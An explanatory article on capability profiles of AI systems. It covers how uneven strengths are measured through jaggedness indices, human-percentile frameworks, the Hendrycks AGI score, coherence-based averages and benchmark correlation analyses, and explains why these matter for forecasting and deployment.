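# Capability profiles of AI systems: why uneven strengths matter for forecasting and deployment

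## What a capability profile is

A capability profile rates an AI system separately on several abilities, such as factual knowledge, planning or visual perception, instead of giving it one overall score as a leaderboard would. Researchers build these profiles because an AI system can outdo experts at one task and fail at another that most people find easy. An overall score is therefore a poor guide to how a system will perform in a particular job.

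The table below compares two invented systems, A and B, with the requirements of two invented jobs. The first two rows give each system's level on four abilities, on a scale from 0 to 10. The other rows give the level each job requires.

| | Factual knowledge | Language | Planning | Visual perception | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| System B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
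| Answering written questions about tax rules | 8 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Running a stockroom from camera images | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |

Comparing the scores column by column shows that only A can answer the tax questions, mainly because B knows too little, and only B can run the stockroom, because A plans and sees too poorly. Comparing averages would wrongly suggest that either system could do either job, since both systems average 6 and both jobs require less than that on average.

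The example assumes that a job fails as soon as one required ability falls short. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) call such a job bottlenecked in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. Driving is one example, because a person with excellent spatial reasoning still cannot drive without having learned the movements. Other work is compensatory: a strength makes up for a weakness, as when careful planning makes up for a poor memory for errands. If the tax job were compensatory, B might still be able to do it. A profile is therefore of little use for judging whether a system can do a job unless we also know how the job combines the abilities it requires.

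### Scores, capabilities and profiles

A task is a single piece of work that can go right or wrong, such as answering one tax question. Developers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. A capability is a lasting ability that helps explain success on many tasks, including tasks that no benchmark contains.

Prunty and colleagues use a high jumper to illustrate the difference between a benchmark score and a capability level. Suppose she has cleared 85% of her attempts. This is like a benchmark score, and it doesn't help much in predicting her next jump unless we know how high the bar was each time. If she reliably clears anything up to two metres and nothing above it, that height is like a capability level, and a spectator can use it to predict her result at any height, including heights she has never tried.

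*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability more formally, as a latent and monotonic property of a system. "Latent" means that testers infer it from results rather than observe it directly. "Monotonic" means that having more of it never hurts. This separates capabilities from propensities, which are tendencies, such as caution, that a system can have too much or too little of. In the paper's example, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 bet has the highest average payoff, $15, and a system can miss it by being too timid or too reckless. A capability profile leaves such tendencies out, although in the paper's experiments capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either did alone.

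*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence from performance, so failing a test does not prove that a system lacks the ability being tested. Passing does not prove that the system has it, either. Prunty and colleagues warn that the short tests psychologists use have probably appeared in language models' training data, which inflates the scores.

Many charts that pass for capability profiles show only benchmark scores. Developers often plot these scores around a circle and label the spokes "reasoning" or "knowledge", but the charts leave out how demanding the test items were. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) argues that a score qualifies as a capability only if the evaluation takes those demands into account.

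A profile's level is the average of its entries, and its shape is the pattern of strengths and weaknesses around that average. A and B both have a level of 6, but A's shape is +3, +2, −2, −3, while B's is flat. The floor of a profile is its lowest entry, which is 3 for A and 6 for B. A spike is a capability far above the rest, and A's knowledge is close to being one.

Real systems can differ in overall level while their profiles have mostly the same shape. Prunty and colleagues estimated profiles over eight capabilities for six systems from Google and OpenAI, using about 19,500 test items. The newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the highest level, 3.70 on their logarithmic scale, and four of the others scored between about 2.6 and 2.9. Factual knowledge, language and social understanding were consistently strong across the six, and reasoning about objects and actions was consistently weak. The main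 exception to the shared shape was planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next system 2.37. A buyer who switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro from one of the weaker systems would have got better planning, but reasoning about objects would still have been one of the weak spots.

### Choosing the dimensions

Whoever builds a capability profile has to decide which abilities to include. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) compares three options.

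A capability profile can be based on cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning. Theories of human intelligence offer about ten to twenty broad categories, few enough to take in at a glance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) uses ten, including perception, learning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition. Such lists suit people who track progress towards general AI or want to explain why a system failed, but they may overlook abilities that humans lack. There is also little evidence so far that strength in an ability such as memory carries over to practical work, and Burnell and colleagues call for studies of that link.

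Practical skills, such as coding or writing, are easier for a buyer to interpret, and many benchmarks already measure them. But O\*NET, the United States government's catalogue of occupations, lists 232 work activities, and its European counterpart ESCO lists about 14,000 skills, so any short selection is somewhat arbitrary. Prunty and colleagues also object that occupational skill lists cover what distinguishes one worker from another and leave out what nearly every adult can do, such as making sense of a cluttered room. Employers can assume that people have these basic abilities, but an AI system may lack them.

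The last option is to base the profile on observed uses, meaning records of what people ask AI systems to do. These records help policymakers see where AI already does economic work, but they lag behind the technology. They omit jobs that nobody has yet given to an AI system, so they are a weak basis for forecasting when a system will be able to do those jobs. A profile based on cognitive abilities can support forecasts further ahead, if those abilities predict performance in practical work.

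### The model and the system around it

A profile can describe a model, which is the trained network itself, or the system a developer builds around it, which includes instructions, an interface, tools such as a calculator or web search, and sometimes other models it can call. The distinction matters because tools can make up for a model's weaknesses. Suppose the stockroom's owner gives System A a program that turns camera images into a written stock list. The model's own perception is unchanged, but the system may now reach 7 on perception. System A still cannot run the stockroom, because its planning remains at 4.

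Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system rather than the bare model, because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together, the parts may be hard to separate, and results for a bare model would not represent what users get. They concede that if the system can search the web, a test meant to measure memory for historical events ends up measuring its searching instead. The model also gets credit for the software around it, as if picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent. They say that human participants in a comparison should at least have the same tools. Morris and colleagues take the simpler approach of comparing a bare model with unaided people, but they grant that the profile of the deployed system may matter more in practice.

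A gap in a model's profile can therefore close without a new model, as soon as someone connects the right tool. Forecasts based only on profiles of models without tools will tend to predict an ability too late when a tool can supply it.

### Where the idea comes from

The observation is older than language models. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform at adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that natural selection had refined perception and movement over a billion years, but abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000, so reasoning seems hard only because people are not very good at it.

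Moravec's paradox has since become a rule of thumb that what people find hard is easy for machines, and the reverse. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects this rule in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He argues that nobody has tested it and that it looks true only because of the tasks researchers like to discuss. They leave out thousands of tasks that are dull because they are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hopeless because they are hard for both, such as picking hit songs. The remaining tasks will show an inverse pattern whether or not the rule is true. Narayanan also points to computer vision, once a stock example of a hard problem, where performance improved sharply around 2012.

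A more modest version of Moravec's paradox, given in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), is that how hard a task is for people is at best weakly related to how hard it is for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they didn't match people at picking out cats in a photograph until the 2010s. This weak relationship is enough to make capability profiles useful, because employers can't reliably guess a system's weak spots from their experience of staff.

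The word "jagged" came later, and accounts of its origin conflict. *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) credits Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, with coining "jagged intelligence". Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* traces the term to the management scholar Ethan Mollick and credits Karpathy with popularising it. Mollick says in his newsletter post *The Shape of AI* that he and his co-authors coined "Jagged Frontier" in 2023.

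These accounts concern two different phrases, and O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, collected the dates of both for the American Dialect Society's mailing list. On 18 September 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Mollick and seven colleagues posted a paper on an experiment with consultants. It described a "jagged technological frontier", with some tasks inside AI's reach and others, seemingly just as difficult, outside it. On 25 July 2024, Karpathy used "jagged intelligence", a term he said he had come up with, for models that solve complex mathematical problems but get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. Mollick replied three minutes later with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy answered that maybe he had come across it. O'Toole infers that the paper probably inspired the later phrase, which is plausible, though Karpathy's "maybe" is weak evidence.

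The education researcher Todd Rose described people's profiles as jagged before either of them used the word. *The Not-So-Golden Mean*, Bauerlein's review of Rose's 2016 book, describes how two people with the same IQ can score quite differently on arithmetic and vocabulary. Systems A and B are in the same situation.

### Uneven compared with what

If people are jagged too, what is special about AI is less obvious. Rose, interviewed in EdSurge's *Ever Feel Just 'Average'?* (2017), said that human traits go together much less than most of us suppose. A tall person, for example, need not be heavy. Karpathy, whom Metz quotes, says nearly the opposite, that human knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "highly correlated" and improve together. Mitchell (2026), in *Jagged Intelligence*, makes the narrower claim that one skill can often predict similar skills in people but does not in AI.

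Measurements of people fall between Rose's view and Karpathy's. Buczylowska and Petermann (2018), in *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults*, gave 444 adults in Germany six tests of abilities such as planning, judgement and verbal fluency. They measured the gap between each person's best and worst results in standard deviations (the usual unit for the spread of scores in a group). After adjustment for age, the gap was between 2 and 3 for 43% of the participants and above 3 for another 15%. Some of that gap is noise, since a person's best and worst results partly reflect good and bad luck. The correlations between tests were still all positive, from 0.13 to 0.42, so a good result on one test made a good result on another somewhat more likely, but not by much.

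AI systems differ from people, then, in their pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Morris and colleagues define a model as jagged only to the extent that its peaks and valleys depart from those of a human population, so a model that matches them counts as smooth. Karpathy argues in his *2025 LLM Year in Review* that we should expect a different kind of intelligence, because the architecture, the training data and above all the optimisation pressure behind a language model differ from those that shaped animals.

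A profile also needs a reference because different abilities have no common unit. A 9 for knowledge is "higher" than a 3 for perception only once someone has fixed both scales. Prunty and colleagues defined demand levels separately for each capability, and they do not assume that a 4 on one equals a 4 on another. Part of the profile shape their six systems share may therefore come from the scales.

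Human performance can serve as the common scale. Testers give the same tasks to a specified group of people and report where the system ranks among them, for instance above 70% of adults. This is the natural comparison for judging whether a system could replace a worker, but the result depends on the group. A system can outperform most adults at programming and still do worse than most programmers.

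A system can also be compared with other AI systems. Statisticians collect the scores of many systems on many benchmarks and look for a few underlying factors that account for them. They need no human volunteers, but Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that the estimates depend on which systems and benchmarks are included. This approach also tends to hide weaknesses that every system shares. If the six systems from Google and OpenAI had been compared only with one another, their common trouble with objects would hardly have shown.

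The stockroom table measured capabilities against the demands of the task. Raters judge how much of each capability an item requires, on a fixed scale, and a system's level is roughly the demand at which it starts to fail. This estimate does not change when a competitor releases a new model. It can be compared directly with the demands of a job if someone has rated the job on the same scale, but nobody has done this for most real work. Prunty and colleagues judged such rating impractical across a whole organisation, so they had employees weigh the importance of each capability instead. This lets them compare systems for a given activity, but not check whether any system meets the activity's demands.

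## Measuring a system's profile against people

Morris and colleagues discuss comparing an AI system with either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts in the task. Data on ordinary adults are easier to find, but experts are the better comparison when the concern is jobs or danger. For example, a hacking group that already has good programmers gains little from a system that only codes better than the average adult.

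In January 2026 Morris and colleagues proposed a way to turn such comparisons into a profile, and the profile into a single number for how jagged it is.

### The jaggedness index

The first step puts every task on the same scale. For each task, testers subtract the human average from the system's score and divide by the human standard deviation. The result, a z-score, is the number of human standard deviations by which the system beats or trails people:

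z = (system's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The worked example compares two Google models with people on two tests. On the AIME 2025, a 15-question American high-school mathematics contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20. Contestants averaged 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the model's z-score is 1.99. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. The model solved 41% of them, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so its z-score is −1.02. If human scores follow a bell curve, the model ranks in roughly the top 3% on the contest and the bottom 16% on the puzzles.

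The second step clips extreme scores at a limit C. If C is 3, any score above 3 counts as 3, and any score below −3 counts as −3. Without a limit, one vastly superhuman score would outweigh the rest of the profile, and a task that no person can do could produce an infinite z-score. Morris and colleagues concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest setting it at a human percentile, such as the 99th (a z-score of 2.3) or the 99.9th (3.1).

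The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores. With only two tasks, that is half the distance between the two scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores of −1.02 and 1.99 give a J of about 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 14.25 on the contest and 75% on the puzzles, which gives z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47 and a J of 0.91. The average z-score rose from 0.49 to 1.38. Morris and colleagues interpret the fall in J as a smoother profile, because the model improved more at visual reasoning than at mathematics.

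J ranges from 0 to C. It is 0 when a system is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task. J therefore measures only the shape of a profile and needs to be reported with the average.

### What moves the index

Morris and colleagues offer the example as an illustration and leave measuring real models to later work. Two tasks are too few to show whether Gemini's capabilities really became more even, but they are enough to show what affects J, including some factors unrelated to the system.

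The two z-scores compare the models with different groups of people. The mathematics score uses contestants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, and the puzzle score uses a general sample. Most adults would score close to zero on the AIME, so comparing the models with them would probably raise both models' mathematics z-scores to the limit of 3.

The choice of tasks matters even more. Suppose testers add a third task on which both models score −3, such as recalling a conversation from last week. The table shows J for each case, with C set to 3.

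| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Published example | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary adults as the standard in mathematics | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Published example plus a third task at −3 | 2.05 | 2.19 |

The trend reverses in the last row, where the newer model comes out more jagged because its strengths grew while its worst weakness stayed the same.

Even when testers agree on which ability to measure, the result can depend on the test they choose. Gemini 3 Pro beat the human average on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-3, from the same organisation, replaces the static puzzles with small games whose rules the player has to discover. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reports that every leading model scored under 1% when it was released, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.37%. Part of the drop came from the scoring rule, which heavily penalises wasted moves. A system that needs 100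 steps where a person needs 10 scores 1%.

The low scores on ARC-AGI-3 did not last. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The model also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. A profile built on ARC-AGI-3 would therefore show either a severe weakness or human-level ability, depending on the month of the test and the software used.

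Clipping causes a different problem by hiding differences between high scores. Suppose a system scores 2 standard deviations above people on one task and 4 on another, and its successor scores 4 and 12. The gap between the two scores grows from 2 to 8. After clipping at 3, however, the first system's scores are 2 and 3 and the successor's are both 3, so J falls from 0.5 to 0. Any system that exceeds the limit on every task gets a J of 0, however uneven it is. Readers can recognize this case when the average equals C, because every score has then hit the limit and J carries no information about shape.

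This matters for safety because Morris and colleagues suggest that a rising, smoother profile may indicate that a system can carry out complex plans. A fall in J could be a sign of that ability, or it could mean only that the system's scores have reached the top of the scale.

Each test also has a maximum score, and in the Gemini example these maximums take effect before the limit does. A perfect score gives a z-score of 2.50 on the AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. A system with perfect scores on both would therefore have a J of 0.47, purely because of how the human scores are spread.

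### Percentiles on ten faculties

In Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, which Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026, one large group of people does the same tasks as the systems, which avoids some of these problems. The framework also fixes its list of ten faculties in advance. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (such as planning and resisting an impulse). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the eight.

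In the first of three testing stages, a system attempts a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Some tasks should isolate a single faculty so that testers can trace a failure to a cause. The tasks should also vary in difficulty and format, because the format alone can raise or lower a score. Testers should keep the tasks private so that they stay out of training data, and an outside party should audit the tasks and results.

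People then do the same tasks under the same conditions as the AI system. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, so that the sample is broad but the people in it have developed the knowledge that real situations require.

In the final stage, testers calculate what share of the people in the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. A system below the median on any faculty is likely to struggle in at least some real situations. One above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many such situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile rather than the sample's best score because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

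Few people would score above the median on all ten faculties. Even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, higher than any that Buczylowska and Petermann found between their tests, only about one person in eleven would do so, assuming bell-curve scores. A perfectly flat profile is thus unusual for one person, though it matches the average of a large group. An employer who replaces a worker with a system that has such a profile should still expect it to be worse at some of the things that worker does best.

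Percentiles also have the same weakness as clipping. Two systems that outperform everyone in the sample get the same percentile, even if one is far ahead of the other.

The framework is still mostly a plan, and the profiles that Burnell and colleagues publish are of hypothetical systems. The researchers consider existing benchmarks useful for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but see large gaps in the benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are also fully public. To fill the gaps, they launched a contest on the data-science site Kaggle. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon recounts that entrants designed tests for those four faculties and for executive functions. Until such tests exist and a sample of people has taken them, researchers can't fill in about half of the profile with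 much confidence.

### One score for general intelligence

An earlier paper, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), did score real systems. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its categories come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities below those.

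Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad domains and gave each of them 10 points out of 100.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
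| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, language and mathematics, and 28 of the other 70. Its only zero was for storing new information, such as remembering tomorrow what a user told it today.

These figures are less exact than they look, because both the grading and the human standard depend on judgement. The definition consists of task descriptions and examples that anyone can use to grade a system by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may arrive at different scores. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing efforts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every area tested, which is a higher standard than an ordinary graduate would meet.

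Each domain is also capped at 10 points. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a successor that proved new theorems would score no higher there. The score can therefore show which human abilities a system still lacks, but not whether it far exceeds human level in a domain, which matters more for judging whether a specialized system is dangerous.

#### How much each ability should count

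Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten domains equally to reward breadth, but grant that other weightings could be reasonable. The choice affects the total considerably. Three of the ten domains cover memory, for instance, whereas Burnell and colleagues have one faculty for memory and another for learning. Averaging the three memory domains into one, and weighting the resulting eight domains equally, would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 65% but GPT-4's only from 27% to 29%.

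Counting bodily skills could lower an AI system's total score. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its "actuators or sensors". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives sensorimotor ability half the weight and splits the other half among quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. GPT-5 averages 77.5% in the four of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains that are closest to these kinds of reasoning. If it scored zero on the sensorimotor half, its total under the 2026 paper's weighting would be about 39%.

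*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes the underlying theory, which psychologists developed without any verdict on AI in mind, from later, discretionary choices about how to adapt the tests, what weights to use and what standard to set for passing. The people who make those choices should disclose them. The evidence for the theory does not validate a total score of 57%.

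A different objection concerns the averaging itself. A plain average lets a strength cancel out a weakness, as if general intelligence were a compensatory combination. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an essential ability at zero should drag down the whole. His method uses a family of averages with a setting, p, that controls how much weaknesses count:

average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

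Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. For two domains at 90 and 10, the three averages are 50, 30 and 18. Fourati averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 24%.

The principle is sound for work that needs every ability, but the results depend heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero would make many of these averages zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing its zero for memory with one hundredth instead would raise the mean to about 39%, although no test can distinguish between those two levels of memory.

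Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that improves only in memory storage, from 0% to 30%. The ordinary average rises by 3 points, but the geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. This difference matters for forecasting because, if a job really has a bottleneck, a system's performance at it may change little through years of progress in other abilities, then improve sharply after a modest gain in the weakest one.

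Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They say a system that scores 90% but has no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total score. They also describe "capability contortions", in which developers use a strength to cover a weakness. For example, a model that cannot store what it learned in one session may be given a very long text at the start of the next. They think this workaround is costly, fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context, and can mislead people about how close AGI is. A buyer has less reason to object if the workaround lasts for the whole job.

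#### Later scores

In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A month later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society compared the model's published results with the tests researchers had proposed over the years and found that many of the proposed dimensions had not been directly evaluated. The 57% figure describes a model from 2025, so quoting it as the state of AI at the end of 2026 would be misleading.

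In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue that closing most of the remaining gap in the score needs only ordinary research and engineering. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, estimates a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. These dates do not show when particular jobs will be automated. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their measure does not directly predict automation, and a system with a total score of 57% could do a job that needs only language and mathematics.

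### Whether human faculties suit machines

All these measures describe machines in categories drawn from people. Hendrycks and colleagues defend this by arguing that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. These categories are also practical because employers built most jobs around human abilities, so a list of those abilities is a sensible place to look for what a system lacks.

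Some researchers doubt that the categories exist inside a language model. People with brain damage can lose the use of language and still do mathematics or play chess, so language is a distinct faculty in humans. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

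Burnell and colleagues define each faculty by what a system accomplishes, not how it does so, so language and reasoning can share all their machinery and still yield different scores. GPT-4 got 6 points for reading and writing and none for reasoning, a difference a user would want to know about.

It is still unclear whether a low score means the same thing in a machine as in a person. GPT-4 could not reliably find the missing letter in a word such as "do_r", yet it received full marks for writing, a combination that would be very strange in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute GPT-4's lost points in this domain to its difficulty with tokens (the chunks of text a language model processes instead of letters), the limited length of text it could take in, and its imprecise working memory. These are separate engineering problems, though they affect a single category of human ability. A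 developer could fix one without fixing the others, so the domain total is a poor guide to how the next model will do on any single reading task.

Categories based on human abilities can also leave out skills that people lack, a risk that Morris and colleagues call an "anthropomorphization trap". Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that some AI systems perceive distance with lasers and generate images directly. Their list includes one such ability, taking in text without seeing or hearing it, and they expect to need more. Ben Goertzel, an early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, calls even the human level "an arbitrary point".

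The objection is weaker when the question is whether a system could take over a person's work, because the person is then the standard, however the system works internally. It is stronger when researchers use a profile to explain failures or predict results on new tasks. Those uses require scores on tests under the same heading to correlate across AI systems, as they do across people. Psychologists established that pattern in people by collecting scores from many individuals on many tests, and researchers can look for it in AI systems the same way.

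## What the statistics of benchmark scores show

Scores on different benchmarks are positively correlated across AI models. A model that outscores others on one benchmark usually outscores them on the rest, which seems hard to reconcile with uneven capability profiles.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on about 15 benchmarks. It used rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark almost as well as its rank on another mathematics benchmark does. The individual correlations are rough because some pairs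 of benchmarks have only a handful of models in common.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

This agreement led Epoch AI to combine 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that each model has one level of capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. An S-shaped logistic curve links the three to the score:

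score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 would score 17% and GPT-5 93%. With a slope of 1, they would score 40% and 66%.

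Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and α by having a computer search for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but the scores overlap enough to connect the models and benchmarks. If an old model and a new one were never run on the same benchmark, a third model that was run on a benchmark from each can link them.

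A single index number per model predicts benchmark scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation between models on average. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which requires interpreting images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. The index estimates the level of a model's capability profile, and the prediction errors show the profile's shape relative to other models.

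Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low general index despite being very capable in its own domain. A low general index therefore does not prove that a model is harmless in a domain such as cybersecurity.

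### Principal components

Ho and colleagues assumed a single dimension from the start. Principal component analysis is a way to check how many dimensions it takes to describe the scores.

On a graph with mathematics scores on one axis and coding scores on the other, each model is a dot. If the dots lie close to a sloping line, a model's position along the line is nearly enough to work out both scores. That line is the first principal component. The second component is the direction, at right angles to the first, that accounts for the most remaining spread. The procedure is the same with 30 benchmarks, but the graph has 30 dimensions. Each component amounts to a weighted sum of the benchmark scores.

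Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports such an analysis from late 2025, which used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance in scores. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model ranks high on it by doing well across the benchmarks.

The second component was only slightly larger than what random data of the same size would produce. It gave positive weights to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on a computer, and negative weights to video understanding, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five highest-ranking models were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". The result shows that developers can give models different capability profiles, but the models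 dated from 2024 and 2025, so it is a poor guide to what Claude is good at now.

Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores using the scores of similar models. This probably makes the models' capability profiles look a little more alike than they are.

### Why scores can agree when profiles are uneven

Benchmark scores can be highly correlated across models even when the models' profiles look very uneven compared with a person's. The table shows scores, in per cent, for three invented models and an average person.

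| | Knowledge test | Coding test | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 70 | 15 |
| Average person | 50 | 40 | 85 |

The correlation between any two tests is exactly 1 across the three models, and the first principal component accounts for all the variance. Yet Model 3 scores 30 points above the average person on knowledge and coding and 70 points below on the puzzles.

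The correlation between two tests depends only on whether models that score above the models' average on one also score above the models' average on the other. The averages themselves don't affect it, so it would be the same whether the models averaged 10% or 90% on the puzzles. A weakness that all models share therefore appears in the statistics as a property of the test. In the ECI, the puzzles would get a high difficulty, even though people find them easy.

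Even with a single dimension of capability, models can also match people at very different times in different domains. Suppose the knowledge test has a difficulty of 1.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale. A model then matches the average person's score of 50% at a capability of 1.5, which GPT-4 had passed in 2023. Suppose the puzzles have a difficulty of 3.2 and a slope of 4. GPT-5 would score about 10%, and a model would need a capability of about 3.63 to match the average person's 85%. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At that rate, a model would match people on the puzzles about 1.8 years after GPT-5, with a range of 1.5 to 2.2 years across the interval. The two dates are more than four years apart, even though every model in the example has a profile of the same shape.

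### Release dates and model size

Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from progress over time. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds shoe size is a poor predictor of vocabulary. Release date has a similar effect among AI models. METR Time Horizons, a measure of how long a task AI systems can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and those models would rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Epoch AI contrasts it with Fiction.liveBench, which covers only models released since December 2024 and is more likely to rank some of them differently than other benchmarks do.

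Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. For each benchmark he fitted a line to the scores over time, then analysed how far each model's score was above or below the line. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) did a similar analysis of 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard in July 2026. He extracted three factors, which resemble principal components but describe only the variation that the benchmarks share. Adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 percentage points, which includes zero. When Zhu counted each underlying model once rather than once per configuration,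 the drop was 24.1 points. A strong general factor remains in both studies after the adjustment, so release dates explain part of the agreement but probably not most of it.

Adjusting for date also removes the real improvement in newer models, so whether to adjust depends on the decision. Someone choosing between two models released in the same month should prefer the adjusted figures, and Zhu advises such buyers to compare models within one release window. The unadjusted figures are more relevant to someone forecasting how models will improve over the next five years.

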